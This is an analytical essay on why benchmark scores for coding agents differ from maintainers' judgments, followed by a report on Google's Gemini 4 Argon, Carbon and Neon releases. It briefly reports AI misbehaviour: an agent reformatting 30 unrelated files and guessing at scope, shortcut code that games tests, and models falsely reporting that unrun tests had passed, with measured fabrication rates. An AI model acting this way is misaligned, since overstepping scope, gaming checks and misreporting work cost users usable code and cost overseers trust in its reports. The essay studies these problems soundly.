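The manager of the online shop might tell a coding agent, "Customers are complaining about our emails. Can we give them a settings page?" The manager doesn't say which emails the customers mean or what the page should look like. People often write to models this way. In *WebCraftBench*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) collected 369 requests for web apps from a company's internal site. They classed 63 percent as not fully specified, and half of the requests were no longer than 105 characters.

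The agent finds in the code that the shop sends order receipts, shipping notices and weekly offers. It builds a page with one switch, labeled "Receive emails", stores the customer's choice, and makes the mailing program check it before sending any email. The hidden tests log in as a customer, turn the switch off and confirm that no weekly offer goes out. Both these tests and the shop's older ones pass.

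Then a maintainer reads the code to decide whether to *merge* it, which means to accept it into the project, and finds several problems.

| What the maintainer looks for | What the agent did | Did the tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirements | Its switch also stops receipts, which customers need for returns | No, they checked only the offers |
| Fit with the project | It wrote a new switch, although the shop's other pages share one | No |
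| Readability | It pasted the same long check into three files | No |
| Appearance | On a phone, the switch covers its own label | No |
| Asking when unsure | It guessed that the manager meant every email | No, there was nobody to ask |
| Leaving unrelated code alone | It reformatted 30 files that have nothing to do with email | Only if that had broken something |

The maintainer sends the change back with comments. The agent limits the switch to weekly offers, uses the shared design and undoes the reformatting. The maintainer then merges the second version. Both versions pass every test, so a benchmark would score them the same.

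Someone could have written a test for the receipts, but only after noticing that receipts were at risk. Benchmark builders usually avoid this problem by describing the task fully. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), an announcement by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, quotes such a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0. The agent must write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library. It has to guess very little if it follows the instructions exactly, because they list the functions it can leave out, the odd cases the tests will cover, and the required speed, which is 5,000 times that of the original.

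A good engineer would have asked the manager, "All emails, or only the offers?" An ordinary coding benchmark can't reward that question, because the agent works alone until it stops. Tasks taken from public projects also lose context. OpenAI has pointed out that the original problem descriptions were often part of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the description, the merged code and the tests do not always match.

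### How maintainers judged code that had passed

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, measured how often maintainers would refuse code that passes a benchmark's tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI later abandoned as faulty and contaminated. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of its tasks. They decided whether they would accept each change and gave a main reason for each refusal. In its main analysis, METR used the maintainers' decisions only for changes that had passed the tests and counted the rest as refused.

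Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. It did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human changes. METR divided every model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a score of 100 percent meant doing as well as the human contributors.

The models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their pass rates after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it. These gaps imply that about 58 percent of the models' attempts passed the tests, and that maintainers would have merged 23 percent of all attempts, or 33 percent after the adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

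The 68 percent figure is based on only 47 changes and has a standard error of about seven points, which METR's error bars don't include. The adjusted gap would shrink to about 16 points if the true figure were 54 percent and grow to about 30 if it were 82 percent, so the gap is real but its exact size is uncertain.

Maintainers refused some changes over style or the project's conventions. They refused others for more serious faults that the tests had missed. These changes did not fix the reported problem, or they broke other code.

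METR made the review easier for the models by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests and by removing leftover debugging files by hand. But each model had only one attempt and never saw the reviewers' comments, whereas the agent in the shop got a second try. METR expects better instructions to solve many of the quality problems, and does not present the gap as a limit on what models can do.

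The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was a year old when Google announced Argon, so current models may write better code than those tested. The tasks were also small, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs. A settings page needs far more code, which gives a maintainer more to object to.

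### Grading code as a maintainer would

Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark is an attempt to grade this missing part automatically. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the method, which version 2.0 largely keeps. Maintainers of well-known public projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, meaning that failing one is serious enough to reduce a solution's score to zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total of the criteria the solution meets.

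One task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, shows what a blocker can catch. The agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in the program. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error output, which the maintainer had made a blocker. Both methods currently print to the same place, so the user sees the right text and a test of that text would pass. But if a programmer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would go to the file, and the rest would stay on the screen.

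Several of the grading methods would have caught faults in the shop's settings page. A scope check limits which files an agent may touch and how many lines it may change, so reformatting the 30 files would have failed that check. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the old code and requires them to fail, because a test that passes before the settings page exists doesn't show that the page works. A language model reviews the change for readability and style against the maintainer's written instructions. A language model also adapts the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, which avoids the unfair failures that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

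Version 2.0, published in October 2026, put more weight on thoroughness. If the request mentions a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a neighboring part, the agent should find and fix both. Compared with version 1.1, the new tasks have 43 percent more blockers, and their reference solutions change 89 percent more lines.

Eight models that had scored between 44 and 55 percent on version 1.1 spread out to between 18 and 46 percent on version 2.0. Cognition both enlarged the tasks and tightened the criteria, so either change could explain the wider spread. Still, models with nearly equal scores on one test can score far apart on a harder one.

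Cognition has a stake in these results because it sells coding agents and trains its own model, SWE-2. However, SWE-2 fell from third to sixth of the eight models when Cognition introduced version 2.0 of the benchmark, so the company evidently did not design the new version to favor its own model. A better reason for caution is that the tasks are private and Cognition publishes the scores itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page carries the label "Not enough info".

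FrontierCode's criteria also reflect the preferences of the maintainer who wrote them. METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged, so another maintainer might have chosen different blockers. Using a fixed list makes the grading more consistent, but not more correct. FrontierCode doesn't reward agents for asking good questions, either. Cognition's ideal agent works out what the user wants and finishes "without repeated corrections or clarifications".

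### How the better test-taker can be the worse colleague

A model with a higher pass rate can be less useful than another if a smaller share of its passing code is fit to merge. In a hypothetical example, a company gives two models the same 100 requests.

| Out of 100 requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that pass the tests | 80 | 74 |
| Share of those that a maintainer would merge | 50% | 65% |
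| Changes merged | 40 | 48 |
| Changes that pass but that a maintainer refuses | 40 | 26 |

A would score six points higher on a benchmark, but B would give the company eight more usable changes. B provides more usable changes as long as maintainers would merge more than 54 percent of its 74 passing changes, because 54 percent of 74 is about 40, the number of usable changes from A.

The refused changes also take up reviewers' time, because a person has to read every change that passes the tests, while a computer discards failing ones in seconds. If each review takes half an hour, the company spends 40 hours reviewing A's changes, or one hour per merge, and 37 hours reviewing B's, or about 46 minutes per merge. An engineer who reviewed A's work all week might well call it disappointing even if A's score was accurate.

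METR's data suggest that maintainers might rank GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 differently than the benchmark's tests do. METR estimated how long a task can take a person before a model fails at it half the time. GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4 on the tests, at 39 minutes to 35, but behind when maintainers judged the code, at two minutes to four. METR also found GPT-5's code quality much weaker than that of Anthropic's models. The time estimates are very rough, though, and METR trusts only the large overall difference between test results and maintainers' decisions.

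Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) reports another reversal. SWE-2 beat GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 2.1, by 92.8 percent to 89.9, but trailed it on FrontierCode 1.1, by 50.0 to 53.3. This has a simpler explanation than the invented example, which is that the older test had become too easy to tell the two models apart. Astra led by 57.9 to 27.3 on the much harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, so a harder automatic test corrected the order without judging whether the code was fit to merge.

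### Getting it right every time

A pass rate also doesn't show how predictable a model is. A model that always solves the same 80 percent of tasks and never the others would score 80 percent, and so would one that solves every task four times out of five. The first is easier to work with because its users learn which tasks to give it, while users of the second have to check everything.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this kind of consistency in *Humanity's First Exam*, though it is not a coding test. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One, for example, requires counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The model answers each question in a single reply without tools. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on one try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close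 variants of the same question.

The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed in four tries, so the exam overstates how often models fail at simple things in general. But small failure rates matter more in coding than in conversation, because a coding agent takes many steps. An agent that gets each step right 97 percent of the time will get through a 20-step job without a mistake only 54 percent of the time. Agents can correct themselves when a test fails, but they are less likely to notice a mistake that no test reveals, like the missing receipts.

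### Why front-end design resists automatic grading

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. This suggests that models may struggle with front-end design. An agent that checks its new settings page from a screenshot has to notice if a switch covers a label, and so does any model that grades the page.

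A grading program needs a rule for what is correct, but a page can be good in many ways. The shop could list its email options in a column, group them on cards or put them behind tabs. A program that compared the page with a designer's version would penalize every good alternative. Even when the task is to copy a given design, measures of overall similarity can miss what bothers people. *DOne* (2026), which describes a system that turns designs into code, reports that human evaluators heavily penalized small local flaws to which the overall measures were less sensitive.

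Reading the code does not solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues point out that one broken button on the first page can block access to features whose code is all there. If the agent left the settings page link out of the account menu, a grader reading the files would find a complete page and a test that opened its address directly would pass, but customers would never find the page.

One remedy is to let a model click through the page as a customer would. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 6,858 pairs of web apps that people had already voted on. A model that saw only the code predicted the person's choice 65.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding a record of 30 actions in each app raised this to 69.1 percent, but the extra evidence made no clear difference when a different model was the judge. Liu and colleagues note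 that when a check fails, the app may be broken or the grading agent may have missed the button.

### How people vote on pages, and how the votes go wrong

Many evaluators therefore ask people to judge what models build. On Code Arena, a site for comparing coding models, a visitor types a request such as "Build a markdown editor with dark mode." Two models, whose names the visitor can't see, each plan the work, create the files and produce a running app. The visitor tries both apps and votes for one. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* lists what voters should consider, including whether the app works, ease of use, how closely it follows the request, and taste. The site combines the votes into a rating for each model.

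In *FigmaEval*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 84 design briefs to carry out in Figma, a program designers use to lay out screens before anyone codes them. Professional designers saw two models' work in random order, without the models' names, and chose the better one. Claude Opus 5.5 was rated 1220 and GPT-6 Astra 1138. That 82-point lead means designers would prefer Opus's screens to Astra's about 62 percent of the time.

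Blind votes like these are the most direct way to check the employee's complaint about Gemini 4's front-end design, but the 11 models did not include Argon. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a small Google model released in May, came last, winning 14 percent of its comparisons. All the models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, which may have helped the Claude models.

Votes can be wrong, however. For *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had two experts recheck 100 votes from Code Arena's predecessor by trying the running apps. The experts' verdicts matched the original vote only 53 percent of the time, or 77 percent if ties are left out. The two experts agreed with each other 65 percent of the time, while another pair, working from a written list of requirements, agreed 92 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore came from people looking for different things. But the list may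 have left less room for taste, and votes should reflect taste too.

Professional designers disagree too. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 of them to judge the same 600 pairs of phone screens. On average, two designers chose the same screen 62 percent of the time. Some liked sparse layouts while others wanted more options in view, and they also disagreed about dark backgrounds and decorative pictures. They agreed most about forms, at 72 percent, and much less about login pages and media players. A settings page is mostly a form, so opinions on it should vary less than on a shop's front page.

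Voters may also respond to features that are easy to notice. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes on chat answers in French and found that bold text and a varied vocabulary were associated with winning. *compar:IA* (2026), the report on the French government site that collected such votes, warns that a fast answer may seem more reliable than a slow one and that some people vote without reading both. Voters can make similar mistakes with pages, such as choosing one that looks better than its rival but fails to save the customer's choice.

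Code Arena's voters usually see a new app only briefly. Chi and colleagues kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes with the two apps. Voters can't learn in ten minutes how hard the code will be to change next year, and a new app has no existing pages to match. The requests also include games and simulations, so a model's overall rating may be a poor guide to how well it builds shop pages. Arena (formerly LMArena) publishes separate rankings by type of request, which help with this.

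Large numbers of votes cancel out random disagreement. If 55 percent of all possible voters would prefer one model's pages, about 400 votes are enough to distinguish that from an even split. But more votes don't correct a bias that most voters share, such as preferring polish to function.

### Why scores are still informative

METR's study also supports the benchmark to some extent. The length of task that models completed half the time rose from four minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when judged by the tests, and from two minutes to eight when judged by the maintainers' decisions. The tests greatly overstated the newer model's ability, but both measures showed an improvement. GPT-5 was an exception, since the maintainers' decisions put it level with the oldest model in the study.

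Different kinds of grading also produce similar rankings when the differences between models are large. Cognition's September table lists seven models' scores on both DeepSWE, which grades by tests, and FrontierCode 1.1. GPT-6 Astra was first on both and Cognition's older SWE-1.7 was last, but the order of the five models between them differed. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, was second on FrontierCode but sixth on DeepSWE. A company could safely use either benchmark to rule out SWE-1.7, but not to choose between Fable and its closest rivals.

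Automatic grading of design works better for ranking models than for judging single pages, because a grader's errors partly cancel out over many pages. Liu and colleagues had an agent explore each generated app and other models score it. Their ranking of 17 models had a correlation of 0.89 with Code Arena's, where 1 would mean the same order. In FigmaEval, automatic grades put nearly nine in ten pairs of models in the same order as the designers' votes, but matched the designers' choice in only 77 percent of individual comparisons.

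The automatic grades understated some differences between models. Opus scored 86.7 and Astra 85.7, but Opus won 78 percent of its comparisons with other models, while Astra won 68 percent. At the bottom of the ranking, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash were half a point apart, but designers chose DeepSeek's work almost twice as often. A company that saw only the grades could conclude that the models in each pair were about equally good.

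### How reliable a programmer's impression is

Personal experience covers everything in the maintainer's table, including the faults that no benchmark grades, but it is a small sample. In the invented example, maintainers would merge 48 percent of model B's changes and only 40 percent of model A's. If engineers each tried both models on ten requests per model, about 28 percent of them would still get more mergeable changes from A and honestly report that it was better. About 17 percent would see a tie.

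Experts can also be wrong about whether AI helps at all. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, which surprised METR and other specialists. METR's maintainer study makes that result a little less surprising, because code that passes the tests may still need a lot of repair.

Personal taste and habit also shape impressions of a model. Peng and colleagues trained a program to predict a designer's choices. It did better when trained on that designer's past choices than on 20 times as much data from the whole group, so the designers' disagreements partly reflected stable personal tastes. Programmers probably have similar preferences about code. An engineer who has worked with Claude for a year may also have learned to phrase requests in a way that suits Claude, and may blame a new model for misunderstanding them.

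The same model can seem more or less reliable depending on its harness. Chi and colleagues asked an agent to repair game faults that users had complained about. It fixed 55 percent of them within five attempts when its feedback came only from the code, and 76 percent when the feedback came from playing the game. An engineer whose harness could not open web pages would therefore see more broken pages than a colleague whose harness could, and both might attribute the difference to the model.

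Pooling results from many engineers can overcome the noise. Telling a 40 percent merge rate from a 48 percent one takes about 300 requests per model, which 30 engineers could supply by giving each model ten. But their opinions have to be independent. *UI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that relies on blind votes by designers, cites an experiment in which one early approving vote raised a post's final score by about 25 percent. Google's employees shared jokes about the company's AI on a message board with approval votes, so some of them may have expected Gemini to write bad code before they tried it.

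## What users and outside testers found after the release

When Google opened Argon to the public on 13 October, it also published figures on its own engineers' use of the model. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model*, engineers who worked with Argon in Antigravity submitted over 35 percent more agent-written code, while rollbacks fell by nearly a third. A rollback removes a change already in the code base, usually because it broke something. These figures bear more directly on the employees' complaint than any row in Google's benchmark table, because they describe paid work on real programs.

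### Google's productivity figures

The summary of Google's post gives no baseline, so the extra 35 percent is hard to judge. It would be a modest gain if engineers switched to Argon from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had failed almost every task on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It would be more impressive if they had switched from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Neither comparison would show how Argon does against Claude or GPT-6, the rivals some of Bloomberg's sources had in mind.

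The engineers may also have chosen Argon themselves. People who volunteer for a new tool often already work well with agents, and anyone who found Argon disappointing could return to another model and drop out of the figures. Assigning the model to engineers at random would have avoided this problem, but the summary mentions no such experiment.

Engineers can submit more agent-written code without producing more code overall. An engineer who used to submit six agent-written changes and four handwritten ones each week, and now submits eight and two, is submitting a third more agent-written changes but getting no more done. Ten small changes may also be worth less than one large one.

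The rollback figure is more informative, because an engineer can't improve it just by submitting more changes. A fall of "nearly a third" would be a real improvement whether it refers to the number of rollbacks or to the share of changes rolled back. Suppose a team used to submit 1,000 agent-written changes a month and roll back 30 of them, and now submits 1,350. If the number fell by nearly a third, the team now rolls back about 20 changes a month, or 1.5 percent instead of 3. If the share fell by that much, it is now 2 percent, or about 27 changes a month.

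Rollbacks only reflect faults that somebody notices quickly, though. The final version of Argon had been in use for a few weeks at most, so a bug that takes three months to surface would not have counted yet. Engineers also seldom roll back code just for being repetitive or hard to read. But at Google, a colleague normally has to approve a change before it is merged. If the 35 percent counts approved changes, it is closer to a measure of merged code than a benchmark's pass rate is, and it is fairly good evidence that Argon was useful to its users.

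About 100,000 Google employees write code with Antigravity every day, according to APPSO's *给Gemini道歉，请自觉排队* (2026), a Chinese article about Gemini's recovery. Melvin Johnson, who led Gemini's post-training, said in a talk on 12 November that engineers try candidate versions of a model on their own tasks, without knowing which is which, and choose the one they prefer. His team then turns the models' failures, such as an edit that broke working code, into new training tasks.

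At launch, Kavukcuoglu wrote that "thousands of Googlers" praised Argon's strengths in specialized coding and other work. If about 100,000 people also used Antigravity in September, 5,000 people praising Argon would be 5% of them.

Johnson's account also makes crude benchmaxxing less likely, since a company that asks its engineers to help choose between versions is not relying only on test scores. But he was describing Gemini 4 as a whole, after three of its models had come out, so it is unclear how much of this Google did for Argon. Training on the work of Google's engineers could also make the model more helpful to them than to customers with different tools and habits, in which case the productivity figures would overstate what outsiders could expect.

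### The Chrome refactoring

In one of Google's examples, the Chrome team used Argon to refactor Chromium, the open-source program on which Chrome is built. *Refactoring* means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Chromium has about 40 million lines of code, and the team separated the code that handles webpages from an old folder of roughly six million lines. Google said the team finished months of work in weeks.

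Separating two parts of a program mostly means finding and changing the places where they depend on each other, so Argon may not have rewritten six million lines. But unlike a tidy benchmark task, the job had no hidden tests written in advance, and a mistake could affect a browser that billions of people use. If the work went as Google described, Argon could handle at least one very messy job.

One success chosen for an announcement can't show how often such jobs fail. The Chrome engineers know their code extremely well and could presumably correct Argon when it went wrong. The estimate of "months" is Google's guess about what would have happened without the model. Google said users will be able to move a live webpage between tabs, side panels and floating windows without reloading it, and that a category of crashes will disappear. Chromium's code is public, so outside programmers can check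 whether the new structure is any good.

The other internal results were mostly about speed. Argon made xTB, a quantum chemistry program, 2.3 times as fast, and a small Gemma model 2.85 times as fast at producing answers. In Google's toolkit for building agents, it cut session preparation time by 40 percent. These gains are useful, but in this kind of work, as in a benchmark, a number shows immediately whether a change has succeeded. The results are better evidence that Argon is good at "specialized" coding than that it is good at everyday coding.

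Google also reported that attempts at shortcuts, like the line that rejected only a second SAVE10 in the online shop, fell to 2 percent on coding benchmarks. If the measurement is accurate, very little of Argon's score came from such shortcuts. The measurement would not detect code that works without shortcuts but that a maintainer would reject.

### Messy, real tasks

The best outside evidence for the employees' complaint is Argon's result on FrontierCode 2.0, where it trailed GPT-6 Astra by 16 points and Claude Opus 5.5 by 20. Argon also trailed both models on Vals AI's Code Migration test, but it was only about four points behind Astra and six behind Opus.

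A developer who tested Argon on working code got a much better result. *Two Hours of Carbon* (paddo, 2026) describes a private test on a production monorepo, a single repository that holds all the code for a set of live programs. Argon had 16 clean runs out of 20 in October. Google's next model, Carbon, had 17 in November, which paddo called the best result so far. Unless an earlier model had also reached 17, none had beaten Argon's 16.

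Twenty runs are too few to rank models. A model with 16 successes could have a true success rate from about 58 to 92 percent, and two equally good models would get different scores more than four times out of five. The test is better suited to showing that a model is usable. A Google engineer who got 16 clean fixes out of 20 from Argon would hardly have called it a failure, but might have remembered the four bad ones.

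The two results are compatible. paddo had the models fix things in one code base, where the developer knew what a good repair looked like. FrontierCode applies the stricter standards of many maintainers. Argon may be good at producing working fixes but less thorough than FrontierCode requires. That would fit the milder complaint that Gemini 4 struggled with certain coding tasks.

Smaller tests are easier to run but less useful for judging how a model handles messy work. *Gemini 4 Argon Draws a Python Reading a Book*, from the Python teaching site Real Python, gives the model short tasks that check whether it uses modern syntax, knows about recent releases, keeps its edits focused and avoids making up functions. Maintainers also care about focused edits, but a model has far more chances to change unrelated code in a program with thousands of files.

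### Front-end design

Reviewers who looked at what Argon draws and builds were more enthusiastic than the employee who found it weak at front-end design. The developer Willison (2026) asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, a picture that a browser draws from code. The task needs some of the same skills as building a web page, because the model has to place shapes with code and get their proportions right. Willison called Argon's drawings excellent at all three reasoning settings and praised the "stylish, accurate bicycle frame" in the best one, which cost 17 cents.

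Willison also gave a reason not to make too much of this. Gemini models have long drawn good SVGs, and Google is the only lab he knows of whose staff have worked on SVG specifically. Some of them have boasted about their models' pelicans. This is mild, open benchmaxxing, and it seems to have given Google's models a real skill. Willison also asked Argon for an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars, a prompt nobody is likely to have prepared for, and included the result as a bonus example.

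Fraga (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Argon surpreende em teste de programação contra Claude Opus 5.5* that Argon also did surprisingly well in a direct comparison with Opus, building a note-taking app with advanced features. Fraga writes for a Brazilian site about Google, and its readers presumably like good news about the company. Unlike the voters on Code Arena, both reviewers knew which model they were judging, and one app or a handful of drawings can't show how often a model fails.

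These were all new creations. The employee who complained works at a company with long-established products, where a new page has to match hundreds of existing ones. The reviews are therefore evidence against a general weakness in visual work, but the narrower complaint, that Argon is poor at matching existing pages, could still be true.

Willison's drawings show that a model's overall score is a poor guide to its visual work. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a cheaper model that Google released in November, scores four points higher than Argon on the Artificial Analysis index, but it drew far plainer pelicans except at its best setting. At "high", Hydrogen used about 5,300 tokens and drew a bare scene for 4 cents. At "xhigh", it used six times as many tokens and drew a scene that could compete with those of Neon, a more expensive model. People who used the same model at different settings could therefore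 sincerely disagree about whether it has any taste.

### A second report from inside Google

Around 9 October, a few days before the public could use Argon, Hugh Langley of Business Insider reported that Google employees were testing a newer version of Gemini 4, code-named Carbon, according to 爱范儿's *Gemini 4新模型曝光！内部口碑直逼Opus 5.5，谷歌已实现RSI？* (2026). Employees were already comparing it with Argon.

One employee told Business Insider that coding with Carbon "feels like Opus 5.5", but said a more accurate judgment would need more testing. *编程体验接近Opus 5.5？* (杨, 2026) reports that, in messages Business Insider saw in an internal channel, another employee also found Carbon comparable to Opus 5.5 and a third called it really good. Google declined to comment.

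The same report provides the best available check on Bloomberg's. Employees' reviews of early versions of Argon were mostly favorable, according to 杨, which supports the people who told Bloomberg that Google had caught up. But one employee thought that an early version still trailed the leading models on some coding tasks and felt more like Claude Opus 5, an older Anthropic model. Bloomberg had reported almost the same complaint ten days earlier. The employee may have been one of Bloomberg's sources, in which case the second report adds little to the first. Otherwise, it shows that at least one person beyond those sources had similar doubts.

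Business Insider also saw documents showing that Google had tested several versions under the code names Argon, Barium and Carbon. Google's internal name for the model customers know as Argon was Barium-B. This makes it considerably more likely that some of the critics had used a version Google never released.

A difference in harness, the software around the model, is now a weaker explanation for the disagreement between employees and customers. 爱范儿 describes Jetski, the tool in which employees tried Carbon, as Google's internal name for Antigravity. Ultra subscribers also used Antigravity, so their harness may have been much the same, though Google's internal version could differ.

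### Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon

Google announced Carbon in late October and at first gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders. It opened the model to everyone else on 10 November (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). Hydrogen followed on 12 November and Neon on 18 November.

| Model | Public release | Standard price per million tokens, input / output | Intelligence Index | Intended use, according to Google |
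|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 13 October | $4 / $20 | 50 | Long jobs with many steps |
| Carbon | 10 November | $4 / $20 | 60 | The hardest long projects and deep research |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | $1.50 / $7.50 | 54 | Fast everyday coding and agent work |
| Neon | 18 November | $3 / $15 | 61 | Deep reasoning in software, office work and science |

The scores for Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon come from a chart in Google's Neon announcement, which Willison describes. Argon's score comes from the October release of version 5 of the index. Carbon scored 59 in October and 60 in November, so small changes to the index or the model may have shifted the other scores by a point too.

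Argon was Google's best public model for only four weeks. When Hydrogen came out, Google still advised teams to rely on "frontier models like Carbon and Argon" for difficult design decisions. Six days later, the chart for Neon left Argon out, and Willison wrote that the announcement "pretends that Argon doesn't exist". Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon also replaced Argon in the Gemini app.

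The later models derive from Argon. Paddo notes that Carbon's model card describes it as "based on Gemini 4 Argon", and APPSO reports that Google adapted Hydrogen and Neon from Carbon. Argon's foundations were therefore sound, and much of the improvement must have come from later training or from more computation per answer. Google says Carbon uses more tokens than Argon to explore and reason.

Carbon took about 30 minutes per fix in paddo's test and wrote more tokens than any other model paddo had tried. At 9:04 on the morning after Carbon's release, paddo started four sessions in parallel on Google's $99.99 monthly plan, at the medium reasoning setting. By 11:08 they had used up the plan's quota. Thirteen runs had finished, and four stopped in the middle of a repair. Carbon used more tokens than Argon and had one more clean run out of 20. A programmer might prefer Argon, the older model,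 although Carbon is ten points ahead on the index.

### SemiAnalysis's verdict and apology

The new models embarrassed some of Google's harshest critics. Two days after Google changed DeepMind's leadership in August, the research firm SemiAnalysis published *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026). "Cooked" is slang for finished, and GCP is Google's cloud business. The firm wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that its odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero".

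Kan and colleagues placed Gemini eighth or ninth among the leading models and did not expect Gemini 4 to change that. They argued that many of the best specialists in reinforcement learning had left and that Google was selling rivals the chips its own researchers needed. More than 20 percent of the AI chips that Google would ship between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 were going directly to Anthropic. On the same day, Albergotti (2026), in *Google doesn't need the LLM crown*, judged Google's best models to be six months behind on coding but thought the company would do well anyway.

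Within three months Carbon was first on the Artificial Analysis index. Dylan Patel, one of the four who had signed the August article, publicly apologized to Google after Carbon's results came out. Around 20 November, SemiAnalysis posted a mock "apology form" addressed to Demis Hassabis. According to APPSO, among the excuses SemiAnalysis ticked were that it had only read what people said on X and that a roommate at Anthropic had persuaded it Gemini was finished. SemiAnalysis offered to remove only the word "is" from "Gemini is cooked" in its headline. "Gemini cooked" is slang meaning that Gemini has done something impressive.

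Hassabis accepted the apology and joked that SemiAnalysis had forgotten to tick the box for underestimating his colleagues. Arthur Douillard, a DeepMind researcher, said his team had kept a printed copy of the article on a desk as a daily reminder, and conceded that some of the problems it described had been real.

SemiAnalysis wrongly forecast what Google could achieve. It could not have assessed at the time whether Argon's scores matched its usefulness, because Argon did not come out until October. The timing of Patel's apology is also mildly unflattering to Argon. The model had been public for two weeks before Carbon's announcement, but Patel did not apologize until Carbon's results were available.

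### Why praise for later models does not settle the doubts about Argon

Bloomberg's sources judged a model that Google had in September. If Carbon is better at coding, they could have been right about Argon, and Google could have fixed the fault they noticed. Some people who praised the newer models also implied that the older ones had faults. According to APPSO, many users on X approved of a comment that Neon had solved everything people disliked about Gemini.

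Johnson's talk suggests that Google saw a similar fault. When training Gemini 4, his team rewarded models for handling unusual cases well, writing code that was easy to maintain, and changing only what the job needed, as well as for passing tests. Maintainers look for these qualities, which ordinary benchmarks don't measure. The team also compared each model's report of its work with the record of what it had done. A model could earn part of the reward if it reported finishing only half a task, but it received a heavy penalty if it reported that all tests had passed when it hadn't run them.

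On a difficult internal engineering test, the rate of such fabrications was 8 percent for a baseline model, about 3 percent for Hydrogen and about 1.5 percent for Carbon. APPSO does not identify the baseline, which could equally have been Argon or an older Gemini. If it was Argon, the difference would help explain why some engineers distrusted that model, because a careful person would check everything if one report in twelve were invented.

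Enthusiasm for Carbon does not prove that Argon was poor, since laboratories usually improve on each model. The praise also has the same weaknesses as the criticism of Argon. It came from a few anonymous employees who had just started using Carbon and gave no examples. The employee who compared Carbon with Opus 5.5 asked for more testing.

By early December, Neon's users were arguing on X about whether Google had quietly made the model worse. すまほん!!'s *「Neonが弱体化した」と指摘するGemini利用者に対して「精神病」とレッテル。Google DeepMind社員、弱体化を否定* (2026) traces the argument to the founder of OsmanticAI. A DeepMind engineer denied the claim and called it "psychosis". A similar dispute took place in September, when employees reported a disappointing experience with Gemini and Google replied that they were mistaken. In both cases, results from repeating the same tasks over several weeks would be better evidence than either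 side's claims.

### The pace against rivals

Some employees had told Bloomberg that Fable and Astra were improving faster than Gemini, and that Gemini 4 would trail them in some areas even at its best. The first claim now looks wrong, at least for overall scores, because Google's best public model rose from 50 to 61 points on the same index between mid-October and mid-November.

Development was slower than the release dates suggest, however. Employees were already testing Carbon before the public had Argon, and APPSO reports that DeepMind develops several generations in parallel, with two teams working on a model's successors while another prepares it for release. Google therefore released at least a year's work in seven weeks. Sundar Pichai told investors in July that he wanted new models almost monthly, so the pace may continue, but four releases close together are not enough to show that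 it will.

The second part of the forecast has been more accurate. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, one day before most people could use Carbon, and Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first at its highest setting. Neon ranked third when it came out on 18 November, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026), so Fable 5.2 was very probably one of the two models above it. The most likely candidate for the other is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also released in November, because the previous Astra and Opus 5.5 had scored only 57 and 58. If GPT-6.2 Astra came out after Neon, Google's best model may since have dropped to fourth.

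Google is therefore close behind the leader in general ability, which almost nobody outside the company predicted in August. Its position in coding is less certain. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) recommends the model for complex coding and analysis. Google reported that Neon ranked first on benchmarks including AutomationBench, which tests business software, and others for legal research and tax work. These are largely areas where Argon was already strong. Neon also ranked second on the Vals Index, where coding makes up a little over a third of the score, and second on the Agent Arena Index for steerability, which is how well a model follows directions.

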